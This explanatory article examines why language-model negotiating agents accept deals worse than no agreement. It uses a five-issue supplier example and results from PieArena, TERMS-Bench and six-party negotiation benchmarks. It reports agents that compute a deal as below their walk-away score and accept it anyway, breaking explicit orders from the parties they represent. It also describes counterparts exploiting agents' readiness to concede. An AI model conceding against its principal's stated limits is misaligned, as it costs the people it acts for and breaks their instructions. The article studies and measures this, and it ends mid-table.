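# Calculation errors and willingness to concede in language-model deals worse than no agreement

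## What a deal below the walk-away score is, and how it comes about

Multi-issue negotiation is bargaining over several terms, such as the price, delivery date and warranty in a supply contract. The two sides usually care about these terms to different degrees, so each can concede on terms that matter less to it in return for terms it values more. Firms have begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for some of this bargaining. Walmart, for instance, uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers, as Liang and Xu (2026) note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. Researchers also use negotiation games with fixed points for every term to test what models can do.

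A negotiating model sometimes agrees to a deal that leaves its own side worse off than no deal. It may have miscalculated, or it may have calculated correctly and agreed anyway. The contract looks the same either way, so telling the two apart takes some care.

### A supplier with five issues

To call a deal worse than none, one needs a value for the deal and a value for walking away. The simplest scheme gives each negotiator a private payoff table, which lists the points that the negotiator earns for each option on each issue. A supplier might have this one:

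| Issue | First option | Second option | Third option | Option in the offer | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 35 | 20 | 5 | second | 20 |
| Delivery | 25 | 15 | 0 | second | 15 |
| Warranty | 20 | 12 | 4 | third | 4 |
| Payment terms | 12 | 7 | 0 | second | 7 |
| Contract length | 8 | 3 | 0 | second | 3 |

The first options add up to 100, the most that the supplier can earn. The buyer's offer has the second option on every issue except warranty, where it has the third, so it is worth 20 + 15 + 4 + 7 + 3 = 49 points. This sum, which the experimenter computes from the payoff table, is the offer's true score. Adding the points assumes that the worth of one term does not depend on the others. A real supplier might care more about a long contract when the price is good, but games with additive scores leave out such interactions so that every deal has one correct value.

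The value of walking away depends on what a negotiator can get elsewhere. Suppose another customer offers an order that the supplier values at 55 points. This fallback is the supplier's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a set of bargaining exercises adapted from business-school courses, define the BATNA's value as the highest payoff a party can secure if the talks fail. They measure a party's gain from a deal as the deal's payoff minus that value, so the supplier's gain from the offer is 49 − 55 = −6. The BATNA's value sets the threshold, or reservation value, below which the negotiator does better by walking away. If the supplier accepts 49, it has made a below-threshold deal. The supplier would be indifferent to a deal at exactly 55, which is not below the threshold, though Zhu and colleagues note that an indifferent party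 may still prefer to leave because of risk, effort or reputation.

The same 49 points would be a good result for a supplier whose only alternative was worth 30. In one variant of the games in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* by Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), a saboteur received more than 100 points if the negotiation failed. No deal could earn more than 100, so every possible agreement was worse for that player than none.

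### From the offer to the answer

To answer the offer well, the supplier's model has to identify which option the offer contains on each issue, look up the points for those options, add them, compare the total with the threshold, and act on the comparison.

A model can misidentify the terms of a deal when they change during the talks. Suppose the buyer proposed the second warranty option two rounds ago and has since withdrawn it. A model that scores the old term will add 12 points instead of 4 and get a total of 57. It can also get 57 by identifying the right option but reading the figure from the neighbouring column. Both count as lookup errors, because a wrong table entry goes into the sum. The tables in experimental prompts can be harder to read than the supplier's. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) reproduces one from a study of repeated negotiation among several models. In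 that table, the options appear as codes in no order of value. On the most heavily weighted issue, the third option earns 44 points, the second 0 and the fourth 27, so a model that reads the entry next to the third option's is off by 44 or 17 points.

In an addition error, the model reads the right entries but adds them incorrectly. The running total for the buyer's offer should go 20, 35, 39, 46, 49, but a model that adds 7 to 39 and gets 56 will finish on 59. Lookup errors and addition errors are the two kinds of calculation error. In both, the model's stated score, which is the total it gives for the deal, differs from the true score. Experimenters can obtain a stated score with a scoring prompt, an instruction to value the offer privately before answering it.

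Many calculation errors don't lead to a bad deal. If the model reads payment terms as 12 instead of 7, it gets 54 and still declines. If it underestimates a deal, it may refuse one it should have taken, but that mistake won't appear among its accepted deals. In the multi-issue exercises of Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 reported its own payoff correctly for only 5.4% of its deals, yet 96.8% of its deals were worth at least as much as its BATNA, presumably because most were worth much more. Errors matter most when an offer is close to the threshold, as the supplier's is.

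A model can compute an offer's score correctly and still make a threshold error. If it computes 49 but wrongly uses 45 as the threshold, it will treat the offer as acceptable. It will do the same if it skips the comparison or gets it backwards. Checking only the arithmetic would miss this error because the stated score is correct.

At the last step, the model may correctly score an offer at 49, write that this is below its threshold of 55, and accept anyway. This is knowing acceptance, where "knowing" refers to the figures the model has produced and implies nothing about its inner life.

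Liang and Xu draw nearly the same distinctions. They had nine models bargain, each against a copy of itself, over the quantity and payment in a supply contract. They told the models to reject any offer that would lose money, and reaching no deal gave a payoff of zero. In the weakest tier of models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one party, against 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the strongest. Liang and Xu write that such a contract may reflect a miscalculated payoff, a failure to check the constraint, or a failure to follow the rule. Their breakdown of the losses does not separate these causes. They label 109 of the 138 losses "revenue miscalculation" only because the buyer paid more than its expected revenue, and 29 "cost miscalculation" only because the seller took less than its cost. A buyer that calculated its loss correctly and signed anyway would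 also be labeled "revenue miscalculation".

The causes can also occur together. If a supplier's model states 57 when the correct figure is 49, and accepts, the calculation error is enough to explain the deal. But the exchange doesn't show whether the model would have walked away or still agreed if it had known the correct figure.

### Why one knowing acceptance does not show a disposition

Dispositional concession is a tendency to knowingly accept deals below the walk-away score that persists across prompts, partners and scenarios. A single such acceptance is only weak evidence of this tendency, because at least three other things could have caused it.

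A model may accept a deal below its walk-away score because its prompt urged agreement. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* repeated the experiments of Abdelnabi and colleagues and report that agents in those games are instructed by default to cooperate and to put reaching a deal first. The original instructions did set a limit, since agents were to prefer any likely deal *above their minimum* to no deal. Still, a model instructed both to accommodate the other parties and to respect a minimum score can face a conflict between the two and may resolve it the wrong way. Its acceptance then reflects how it weighed the two instructions, and it might have refused without the appeal to cooperate. This explanation applies less well to Liang and Xu's models, which were explicitly instructed to reject losses.

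The model may also have failed to act on its own result, for reasons unrelated to the other side. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which Gemma2 27B had to choose repeatedly among several options with unknown rewards, after first working out which option a standard formula favoured. The model identified the right option in its working 89% of the time, but did not reliably choose it. The task had no counterpart, so a tendency to concede cannot explain the lapse.

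Newer systems show something similar on a larger scale. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave eighteen systems situations from a simulated household, a customer-service desk or a coding project, and asked for both the next action and answers to factual questions about the situation. Among the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of the wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. The figure was highest for GPT-6.1, a reasoning model and the most accurate of all. In a further set of artificial situations, where the facts determined the right action, ordinary code that combined a model's own factual answers chose correctly 96% to 100% of the time.

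The parallel with the supplier is imperfect because Li and colleagues asked each question separately. A system could not see its earlier correct answers when it chose, whereas a model that has just written "49" and "55" can. Li and colleagues also warn that a wrong action after correct answers does not prove that the fault lay in the decision, since the questions may have left out something the decision required. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a study of models moving through simple grid worlds, similarly concludes that some failures arise when models turn information into action, but that its measurements alone do not identify the cause of each failure.

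In principle, the direction of a model's errors should help to distinguish the two causes. A model whose answers are only loosely connected to its sums should sometimes refuse an offer that it has scored at 70, whereas one that tends to concede should err only towards agreement. A single acceptance cannot show which cause produced it.

A deal below the walk-away score may also come about by chance. Developers usually run models with some randomness in the choice of words, as Liang and Xu did, so the same model can answer the same offer differently on another run. A model that accepted an offer worth 49 once might accept it in half of all runs or in only one of fifty.

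The results in *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) look more like what a stable trait would produce. Thirteen models haggled over a single price with six kinds of simulated counterpart, and each model's bargaining style varied much less across kinds of counterpart than styles varied across models. The study also gives a reason not to infer dispositional concession from soft bargaining in general, because a model can compromise readily without breaching its reservation value, or breach it despite bargaining hard elsewhere. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly when a deal was possible but held to its reservation value when none was. GLM-5.1 bargained hard when a deal was possible but breached its reservation value when none was.

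Four models in PieArena met their walk-away score (BATNA) in fewer than 99% of deals. Zhu and colleagues suggest "a deal-closing bias that prioritizes agreement" as one plausible explanation, and they may be right. But the same four models, including GPT-4.1, were also the least accurate at reporting their own payoffs. Their accuracy was between 5.4% and 44.8%, while the other nine models scored 80% or more. Calculation errors would explain this pattern at least as well as a bias toward agreement.

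### Why the cause matters

Liang and Xu call the three causes "operationally equivalent" because each leads the agent to accept a contract that its principal told it to reject. This is correct for the firm that has to honour the contract, but the cause matters if the firm also wants to change the model's behaviour or predict it in other settings.

A calculation error calls for better calculation and is little evidence of how cooperative the model is. By its own figures, the supplier's model that signed at 57 was two points better off than if it had walked away. A self-interested negotiator with those figures would have signed too, so the deal isn't evidence of generosity. Telling the model to bargain harder would be a mistake, because a tougher negotiator with the same wrong total would still think the offer worth taking. A model that knowingly accepts a deal below its walk-away score already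 has the right total, so a calculator adds nothing, and whoever runs the model has to change its instructions or its training. If the tendency to accept such deals is general, it may also appear in negotiations that have no payoff table.

A counterpart can also exploit a model's willingness to concede. A buyer who learns that the supplier's model gives way under friendly pressure can apply that pressure every time. Studies of ordinary bargaining show signs of this weakness, though the evidence mostly concerns how much a model gains rather than whether it falls below its threshold. All thirteen models in TERMS-Bench earned less from counterparts whose messages carried informative cues about their stance than from matched counterparts whose messages did not. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to warm messages that drew out excessive concessions. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*,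 Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that models could work out what the other side valued but often gave it away for little in return, and that opening offers influenced the final terms more than the point values did. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that a greedy agent among compromising ones can shift the others' behaviour towards its own demands.

A counterpart could also try to exploit calculation errors, for instance by hiding a poor warranty in a long, cluttered offer. This would work only if the errors fell in the counterpart's favour. Calculating the total correctly would prevent it, but would not protect a model that had computed 49, below its walk-away score, and was going to accept anyway.

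## Checking that the deal really was below the threshold

An apparent below-threshold deal can result from an error in the experiment. The software may have saved the wrong terms, miscalculated the score or compared it with the wrong threshold, or the prompt may not have stated that 49 points was too few. An experimenter can check for these errors without knowing why the model accepted the deal, so it makes sense to check for them first.

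### The recorded terms

When models bargain in ordinary language, the experimenter has to turn each conversation into a set of terms before scoring it. Liang and Xu used GPT-4o-mini to read the whole conversation and return the quantity and the total payment. Code then checked that both were positive, finite numbers. If either failed, a fixed rule took the most recent proposal in the required format that passed the check.

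To audit the procedure, Liang and Xu had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from another company, re-read 300 negotiations. The sample contained the only two deals that had needed the fixed rule, all 24 negotiations that had run out of rounds, and a random 274 others, balanced across the nine negotiating models. The two readings agreed on whether there was a deal in all 300 cases and on the quantity in all 276 deals. They differed on one payment, because a negotiator had entered a price per unit instead of the total. A scan of the whole corpus found four such contracts, which Liang and Xu rescaled to the implied total.

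Four contracts barely affect the study's averages, but the error can change whether a party appears to have lost money on a single deal. In this game the seller's cost is 30 per unit and the buyer resells at 60. Suppose the two agree on 80 units at 45 each. The seller receives 3,600 and earns 1,200, but if the data give 45 as the total payment, it appears to have lost 2,355. At 62 each, the buyer would lose money, paying 4,960 for goods that can bring in at most 4,800. With the same mistake, the data would instead show a profit for the buyer and a loss for the seller. Without the correction, these contracts could have added as many as four false cases to the 29 seller losses in the study.

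The audit can't rule out rare errors. As a rule of thumb, if a check of *n* random cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 1.1% for the 274 cases here. That hardly matters for the weakest models, but it is more than the 0.6% of negotiations in which mid-tier models accepted a loss. The two readers could also have made the same mistake. When losing deals are this rare, it is safer to read all of them by hand and to sample the remaining deals for losses that the extraction missed.

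A fallback rule is riskier when it can pick a deal that the parties have since abandoned. In the benchmark of Abdelnabi and colleagues, six parties negotiate five issues in a construction project. After 24 rounds, the lead party proposes a final deal, which it must enclose in tags for code to read. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues, who repeated the benchmark's experiments, found that when the final deal was unreadable, the code used the lead party's last readable deal.

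Suppose the supplier is the lead party and has proposed the second option on every issue, worth 57 points. If it then concedes on the warranty but formats its final deal incorrectly, the code scores the earlier deal and records 57 instead of 49. Conversely, if the supplier proposed the 49-point deal early on, later won back the better warranty, and then formatted the final deal incorrectly, the code would record 49 instead of 57.

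Carrasco Pollo and colleagues report that the substitution inflated the benchmark's success rates. Their version of the code tolerates small formatting errors and logs a run as failed if it can't recover an answer, though dropping failed runs can also change the results. With the revised code, 40% of Llama-2-13b's runs failed, and the share of its proposals that fell below its own minimum rose from 17.9% to 25.5%. For Mixtral-8x7B, 25% of runs failed and the share fell from 23.6% to 20.1%. The revision also stopped badly formatted answers from exposing a party's private notes to the others, so no single fix accounts for these shifts. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues don't think the bugs invalidate the original results, but they warn that the bugs could mislead anyone testing weaker models.

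The experimenter also needs to confirm that the model itself accepted the deal. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, a separate reproduction of the same benchmark, that the five other parties never vote. The code votes on their behalf, supporting a deal whenever it meets their minimum, so none of them can accept a below-threshold deal. One of them can still end up with such a deal, because a final deal needs the support of only five of the six parties.

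The benchmark counts a proposal as a "wrong deal" if it is worth less to the proposer than the proposer's own minimum. Abdelnabi and colleagues treat wrong deals as a test of correct calculation. Wrong deals are weaker evidence of a willingness to accept a loss, since proposals in the middle rounds are not binding. The rate also varies between set-ups. For GPT-4o mini in the base game, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found 2.69% over 20 games, while García and colleagues found 11.15% over 10.

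### The threshold and the score

Once the experimenter has the right terms, they can recompute the score and compare it with the threshold. The experimenter also needs a rule for ties. Abdelnabi and colleagues write in their paper that a deal's score must exceed a party's threshold, but Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the code also accepts a score equal to it.

The supplier could face such a tie if the buyer offered the second option on price, delivery and warranty, the third on payment terms and the first on contract length. This deal is worth 20 + 15 + 12 + 0 + 8 = 55 points. The supplier should not have accepted it under the written rule, but the code allows it. Counting this deal as below the threshold would record a tie as a failure.

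Ties happen in practice. In one of Abdelnabi and colleagues' published transcripts, the lead party scored a possible final deal at 44, noted that this was below its minimum of 55, and changed two terms to reach exactly 55. Zhu and colleagues use the strict rule in their formal definitions, which require a feasible deal to improve on every party's BATNA. Either rule works if the prompt and the code both follow it, and reporting ties separately avoids the problem.

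The threshold should also reflect what the party gets without a deal. In most of the six-party games a party's minimum equals its no-deal payoff, but the saboteur always does better with no deal. A proposal worth 70 to the saboteur may therefore clear its stated minimum and not be counted as a wrong deal. Some terms can also make a deal unacceptable whatever the other terms are worth. Zhu and colleagues give outcomes with such deal-breakers a value of minus infinity, and code that only adds up the points would miss these deal-breakers.

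Bonuses can also cause errors in this check. According to its prompt, the lead party in the six-party game gets 10 extra points if all the other parties agree. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the evaluation script instead lowered the lead party's threshold by 10 whether or not the others agreed. If the supplier led such a game and one party objected to its 49-point deal, the script would compare 49 with 45 instead of 55 and miss that the deal was below the threshold. If everyone agreed, the supplier would earn 59, and a checker who forgot the bonus would wrongly report a below-threshold deal. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues did not adjust the threshold in their own evaluation, because lowering it enlarges the set of acceptable deals and can inflate success rates.

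The bonus also changes how to read another published transcript, whose figures happen to match the supplier's. The lead party scored its final deal at 49, wrote that this was below its minimum of 55, and proposed the deal anyway. Abdelnabi and colleagues present this as a case where compromising agents may concede too much, though they note that the bonus was available. The model also wrote in its notes that the total would rise to 59 if two reluctant parties agreed, which is what the deal would score with unanimous support.

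Under the rules in the prompt, the lead party would end up 4 points better off than with no deal if every party agreed, and 6 points worse off if the deal passed with one party against. The proposal was therefore a sensible gamble if unanimity was more than one and a half times as likely as passing with one objector. The notes contain no comparison of these chances and no mention of the bonus by name, and at one point they give the minimum as 49. The proposal could have been a gamble, a threshold error or a knowing concession.

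### What the prompt has to say

A deal can be worse than no deal by the experimenter's figures without the model having done anything wrong. For acceptance to count as a failure, the prompt must have given the model grounds to refuse. It can order the model to reject deals below a certain score, or it can state what no deal pays and tell the model to maximise its points. The supplier's acceptance of 49 means something different in each case:

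| What the supplier's prompt contains | What accepting 49 points amounts to |
|---|---|
| An order to refuse anything below 55, and a no-deal payoff of 55 | The model broke the order and lost 6 points. |
| The order, but no no-deal payoff | The model broke the order, though it may have assumed that no deal was worth nothing. |
| A no-deal payoff of 55 and a goal of maximising points, but no order | The model did worse than it could have, without breaking an explicit rule. |
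| Only the payoff table and an instruction to reach agreement | The model did what the prompt asked. The experimenter never communicated the threshold. |

The prompt in TERMS-Bench belongs in the first row. It tells a buyer never to accept a price above its reservation price, and explains that doing so is worse than no deal, which scores zero. Breaches are also easy to confirm because the simulated counterpart always keeps to its own limit. When no price suits both sides, any agreement must therefore breach the tested model's limit. The broader count of "critical violations" is less suitable here because it also includes invalid actions and prices outside the permitted range.

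Liang and Xu's prompts contain an equally explicit order that each side "cannot accept" a negative profit, and they set its objective as maximising its own utility. Under both prompts, a negotiator receives its outside option if the rounds run out, but only the seller's prompt, as printed, lists that option's value, so the buyer's no-deal payoff is less clear. A buyer that accepted a loss still broke a stated rule, and Liang and Xu interpret such cases the same way.

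Abdelnabi and colleagues likewise state both the minimum and the no-deal payoff in their prompts. In every round of the cooperative game, they also prompt each party to be flexible, empathise and look for a win-win outcome, and stress the importance of reaching an agreement, "as long as your minimum score is met". That condition puts the minimum ahead of reaching an agreement, so a party that knowingly settles for less has failed to follow the prompt, even if the encouragement to cooperate contributed.

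Both studies use the phrase "cannot accept", which a model could misinterpret as meaning that the software will block a losing deal. "Do not accept" would be clearer.

### A checklist

1. Find the point in the transcript where the model accepted, and make sure that it was not merely making a proposal or receiving an automatic vote.
2. Copy the terms that were on the table at that moment, and check their units. If the final terms are unreadable, mark the run as failed and report how many such runs there were.
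3. Recompute the score from the payoff table without using the study's own code. Add a bonus only if its condition was met, and look for deal-breakers.
4. Compare the score with the no-deal payoff that applied to this party, and set ties aside.
5. Read the full prompt, including any instructions repeated each round, for an order to refuse, a stated no-deal payoff and any pressure to agree.
6. Run the same checks on a sample of deals that appeared acceptable, since the faults that create below-threshold deals can also hide them.

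## Asking the model to score a deal before it accepts

An experimenter can confirm that a deal was below the threshold and still not know what the model thought it was worth. Some transcripts include the model's arithmetic, but in many the model accepts politely without giving any figures. With a scoring prompt, the model states a score each time it accepts a deal.

### A scoring prompt for the supplier

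For the supplier with the 49-point offer, the prompt could read:

> Before you reply to the buyer, fill in these notes. The buyer cannot see them.
>
> 1. For each of the five issues, write the option in the buyer's latest offer and the points your payoff table gives for it.
> 2. Write the total.
> 3. Write the points you receive if there is no deal.
> 4. Write whether the total is higher than, equal to or lower than that figure.
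>
> Then reply to the buyer. You may accept, reject or make a counter-offer.

If the supplier's model fills in the notes and accepts, the entries show where it went wrong, provided that they are the figures it acted on:

| Points listed | Total | No-deal points | Comparison | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 15, 12, 7, 3 | 57 | 55 | higher | Lookup error on the warranty |
| 20, 15, 4, 7, 3 | 59 | 55 | higher | Addition error |
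| 20, 15, 4, 7, 3 | 49 | 45 | higher | Threshold error: wrong threshold |
| 20, 15, 4, 7, 3 | 49 | 55 | higher | Threshold error: wrong comparison |
| 20, 15, 4, 7, 3 | 49 | 55 | lower | Knowing acceptance |

Having the model list the options as well as the points helps to explain a lookup error. If its notes list the second warranty option with 12 points, the model scored a term that the buyer had withdrawn, whereas the third option with 12 points means that it misread the table.

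The prompt doesn't repeat the terms of the offer or the figure of 55, because repeating either would correct a model that had it wrong. It also doesn't tell the model to reject a low total. A firm might well want that instruction in a working system, but in an experiment it would add a second change, and the experimenter couldn't tell whether the notes or the instruction had affected the result. The grounds for refusing belong in the main prompt, which is the same in every negotiation.

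### What to ask, when, and of which copy

A shorter prompt could ask only for the total. This would disturb the negotiation less, but a total of 57 doesn't show whether the model misread the warranty or added wrongly. Itemised notes do show this, and code can check the addition. However, writing out the entries makes the sum easier. A model that would have guessed 57 may reach 49 once it has written down all five numbers, so itemised notes can undercount the errors the model makes when it isn't asked to score the deal. The difference is probably smaller for reasoning models, which write out long calculations before they answer anyway.

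The notes should come before the reply if the aim is to show what the model had calculated when it accepted. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so a model that has already accepted may write a total that makes the acceptance look sensible. Putting the notes first avoids this, but they can then influence the decision, which notes written after the reply can't do.

The experimenter can avoid both problems by leaving the negotiating model alone and giving a fresh copy the same payoff table and offer. The copy can easily score the offer many times. If it gets 49 in all of 20 attempts, the model can evidently do the sum. But the copy doesn't have the earlier negotiation in its context, so it can't confuse the current warranty with the withdrawn one. A closer substitute is to duplicate the whole conversation up to the offer, ask for the score there, and then discard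 the duplicate. Even this shows only the total that the model gives when asked, and the model in the real negotiation may not have calculated one.

Only notes that the negotiating model writes before its reply can show that it knowingly accepted a deal worse than no agreement, but these notes are also the most likely to change what the model does. Writing a total may improve its arithmetic, and writing the no-deal figure may remind it of a threshold it would otherwise have ignored. Having to account for its points may also lead the model to infer that points matter more than goodwill, and so to concede less. All three effects would reduce the number of below-threshold deals, so an experiment that asks for notes on every offer could make the problem look rarer than it is.

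The remedy is a control group: the experimenter uses the scoring prompt in a randomly chosen half of the negotiations and compares the rate of below-threshold deals in the two halves. Randomising whole negotiations is safer than randomising single offers, because a question in round three can affect what the model says in round four.

The groups need to be fairly large. A common rule of thumb for the number of negotiations in each group is 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% takes 16 × 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.01, or about 204, negotiations per group, while detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes more than 2,300. For models that rarely accept a bad deal, it is more efficient to skip the bargaining and present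 many fixed offers just below the threshold.

Suppose the rate does fall from 20% to 10%, and the notes behind the remaining bad deals are all correct. Then the model accepted those deals knowingly. The other half of the bad deals disappeared when the model had to add up the score, which suggests that it had been miscalculating or not calculating. But a reminder of the threshold might have had the same effect. A third group, whose prompt mentions the 55 points but doesn't ask for a score, would help separate the two explanations.

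### The six-party game and its ablation

No study in this line of work has run that full design. The closest is the benchmark that Abdelnabi and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in 2024. They had models write out their calculations in private and measured what happened when parts of the instruction were missing.

The game comes from an exercise for teaching negotiation. The lead party, a company that wants to build a coastal sports zone, bargains with the ministry that would fund it, an environmental group, a trade union, the neighbouring cities and the local governor. The five issues are the size of the grant (4 options), the location (3), the environmental impact (3), compensation for the other cities (5) and hiring rules (4), which makes 720 possible deals. Only 55 of these meet the minimums of at least five parties, including the company and the ministry, and only 12 satisfy all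 six. Each party speaks four times over the 24 rounds and sees the last six public messages. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each setting 20 times, with the randomness in the models' word choice set to zero.

The full prompt had each agent reason in a private scratchpad, where it scored the deals that others had recently proposed, inferred what the other parties wanted, generated three candidate deals above its own minimum, chose one, and made notes for its next turn. An ablation removes such steps to see what each contributes. The relevant outcome here is the share of "wrong deals", or proposals below the proposer's own minimum.

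García and colleagues later repeated six of the settings with GPT-4o mini, using 10 games for each. The table gives the percentage of wrong deals in both studies:

| Steps in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 22 | 8.85 |
| All | 0 | 19 | 2.71 |
| All except candidates | 1.5 | 26 | 1.92 |
| All except candidates and planning | 2 | – | 1.92 |
| All except candidates and scoring earlier deals | 1.4 | – | 11.15 |
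| Only choosing a deal and planning | 0.9 | – | 10.77 |
| All except scoring earlier deals | – | 24 | – |
| All except inferring preferences | – | 27 | – |
| All except planning | – | 21 | – |

Structured reasoning seems to have helped GPT-4, whose rate of wrong deals fell from 3.6% to between 0 and 2%. It did little for GPT-3.5, whose rate was 22% without the reasoning steps and between 19% and 27% with them. The GPT-4 figures are based on few cases, because twenty games contain roughly 500 proposals, so 3.6% is about 18 wrong deals and 2% is about 10.

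Two rows of the GPT-4 column differ only in whether the agent scored earlier deals. Their rates are 1.5% and 1.4%, a difference of less than one proposal. This comparison shows only that scoring other parties' earlier proposals added nothing when the agent was already instructed to score its own. The prompt without the extra step, which Abdelnabi and colleagues print, still includes an instruction to map each option to its points and add them up. It also mentions a calculator tool, although the published algorithm has no step that runs one.

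Generating candidate deals may be the step most similar to the supplier's scoring prompt, because it asks for deals above the minimum and so requires comparing them with that threshold. Removing this step from the full prompt raised the rate from 0% to 1.5% for GPT-4 and from 19% to 26% for GPT-3.5. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the step helped GPT-3.5 by improving its calculations.

The results for GPT-4o mini differ sharply. At most 2.71% of its proposals were wrong in the three settings where it scored earlier deals, compared with at least 8.85% in the three where it didn't. García and colleagues conclude that skipping the scoring of earlier deals or the candidates improves performance, but by performance they mean the rate of agreement, and their wrong-deal figures suggest the opposite.

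This is the best evidence in these studies that asking for scores reduces below-threshold proposals, but there are reasons for caution. At 26 proposals per game, counting the opening and the final deal, 1.92% is 5 wrong deals and 11.15% is 29. Those 29 may not be independent mistakes, since Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that once one agent makes a bad proposal, others perpetuate it. The gap between the two reproductions is also about as large as the gap between the settings. If Carrasco Pollo and colleagues used the original study's preferred prompt, as seems likely, their 2.69% belongs in the same row as the 11.15% from García and colleagues. Both teams also had to reconstruct the wording of the original ablation prompts.

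### Whether asking changes the bargaining

The same ablation gives some evidence on whether asking a model for scores changes how it negotiates. With GPT-4, removing the scoring of earlier deals did not change the wrong-deal rate but raised the share of games that ended in an acceptable final deal from 45% to 81%. Each setting had about 20 games, so the difference is roughly 9 successes against 16, which chance alone would produce about one time in twenty.

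One possible reason is that an agent with a list of scores holds out for the higher ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues observed something similar when GPT-4 generated candidate deals. It tended to pick those that scored higher for itself, and agents reached agreement less often. With every step included, GPT-4 made no wrong proposals, yet only 15% of its games succeeded. If this explanation is right, a scoring prompt in the supplier experiment could prevent bad deals partly by making the model less willing to concede, and the experimenter might mistake that for better arithmetic.

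Later results don't support a general effect of this kind. García and colleagues found that removing the same step raised GPT-4o mini's success rate only from 70% to 80%, a difference of one game in ten. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran a much wider ablation with GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, switching four steps on and off in all 16 combinations and running 20 games for each. In their version of the scoring step, they told the agent to "calculate your scores for each past suggested deal in the history" and to use the results in reasoning about its next proposal.

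In Carrasco Pollo and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o mini's success rate averages 43% over the eight combinations that include this step and 52% over the eight that don't. For Qwen2.5-72B, the averages are 88% with the step and 86% without it. Both differences are small enough to be chance, and they are in opposite directions. Individual combinations varied far more. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 65% of games with no steps at all, but in only 5% when the prompt had every step except inferring the others' preferences. The researchers conclude that any comparison between models has to take the choice of steps into account.

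The paper's ablation table reports agreement rates but not wrong deals, so it doesn't show whether scoring reduces below-threshold proposals. The paper gives wrong-deal rates only for the base game, where Qwen2.5-72B had 2.12%, close to GPT-4o mini's 2.69%. The variation between combinations is a good reason for a new experiment to include an unprompted control group for each model instead of relying on an effect estimated on another model.

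### What the wrong-deal rate measures

Some evidence supports using the wrong-deal rate as a test of correct calculation, as Abdelnabi and colleagues do. Generally stronger models had lower rates, with 1.4% for GPT-4 and 4% for Llama-3 70b, compared with 19% for GPT-3.5. The published examples from GPT-3.5 also contain the expected mistakes. Agents matched options to the wrong points, added incorrectly and misjudged whether a total met their minimum. One agent listed the same deal three times and scored it at 100 each time.

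But the rate is calculated from the terms of each proposal, not from the sums the agents write in their scratchpads. It therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that knowingly proposes a deal below its minimum, as the lead party may have done in the transcript with the unanimity bonus, from one that can't add. The rate also misses every calculation error that leaves a proposal above the minimum, so a model that always demands a lot can add badly and still have a rate of zero.

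An experiment on the number of players gives another reason for doubt. Abdelnabi and colleagues left out some of the parties but kept the issues and payoff tables the same. The share of wrong proposals by the open model Mixtral was 3% with three parties and 11% with six, and the rate for GPT-3.5 rose from 11% to 19%. The sum was no harder, since each agent had the same five entries to add in every version. The rates alone aren't enough to tell why wrong proposals became more common. More parties make the conversation longer and more confusing, which could cause more reading errors. They also mean more people to satisfy, which could cause more concessions. The increase may also come from the particular parties that joined, since some have stricter minimums than others.

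The instructions could plausibly lead agents to concede. They encourage cooperation in general, and the sentence on how to use the scratchpad calls for a proposal that "balances between your scores and accommodating others". Agents are therefore told to calculate and to accommodate at the same time. A scoring prompt for an experiment on this question should include only the request to calculate.

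The environmental group's payoff table shows how compromise alone can produce a wrong deal. The group cares about only two issues, environmental impact (0, 25 or 55 points) and location (0, 22 or 45 points), and its minimum is 50. An agent that takes the middle option on both gets 47. Abdelnabi and colleagues counted GPT-4's votes on these issues and found that the group's agent often backed the intermediate options, which they attribute to the instruction to compromise. GPT-4's low overall rate of wrong deals implies that it seldom settled for the middle option on both issues at once. If a weaker model proposes the 47-point deal, it may have added wrongly, compromised on both issues without checking the total, or known the total and decided that an agreement was worth falling 3 points short.

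Finally, most of the proposals bind nobody, so evidence about acceptance has to come from a game in which the models vote.

### Private notes before a binding vote

The models do vote in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, which adapts the six-party game to test whether agents can learn whom to trust from past negotiations. Five parties negotiate 20 times in a row, and one of them secretly wants every negotiation to fail. Each negotiation has five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 deals possible. After every proposal, the other four parties vote. The first proposal that four of the five parties support, including the proposer, becomes final. If none passes within 15 rounds, every party gets its no-deal payoff.

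The voting prompt comes close to asking for a score. Each voter first writes two or three sentences of private reasoning, then a public explanation, and then its vote. The prompt lists things "worth weighing" in the private reasoning: first the deal's total value to the voter and whether it clears the threshold, then the options the voter cares about most, the proposer's consistency and the number of rounds left. Some of the resulting notes do state the total. One agent wrote, "This deal scores me 77, over my no-deal 67". But the response has no separate field for the total, so a voter can leave it out and still follow the instructions.

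The study ran two of its models both with and without extended reasoning. These figures come from its baseline, in which the agents received no trust scores and each version played 200 negotiations:

| Model | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Share of those deals below a party's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast with reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% |
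| GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
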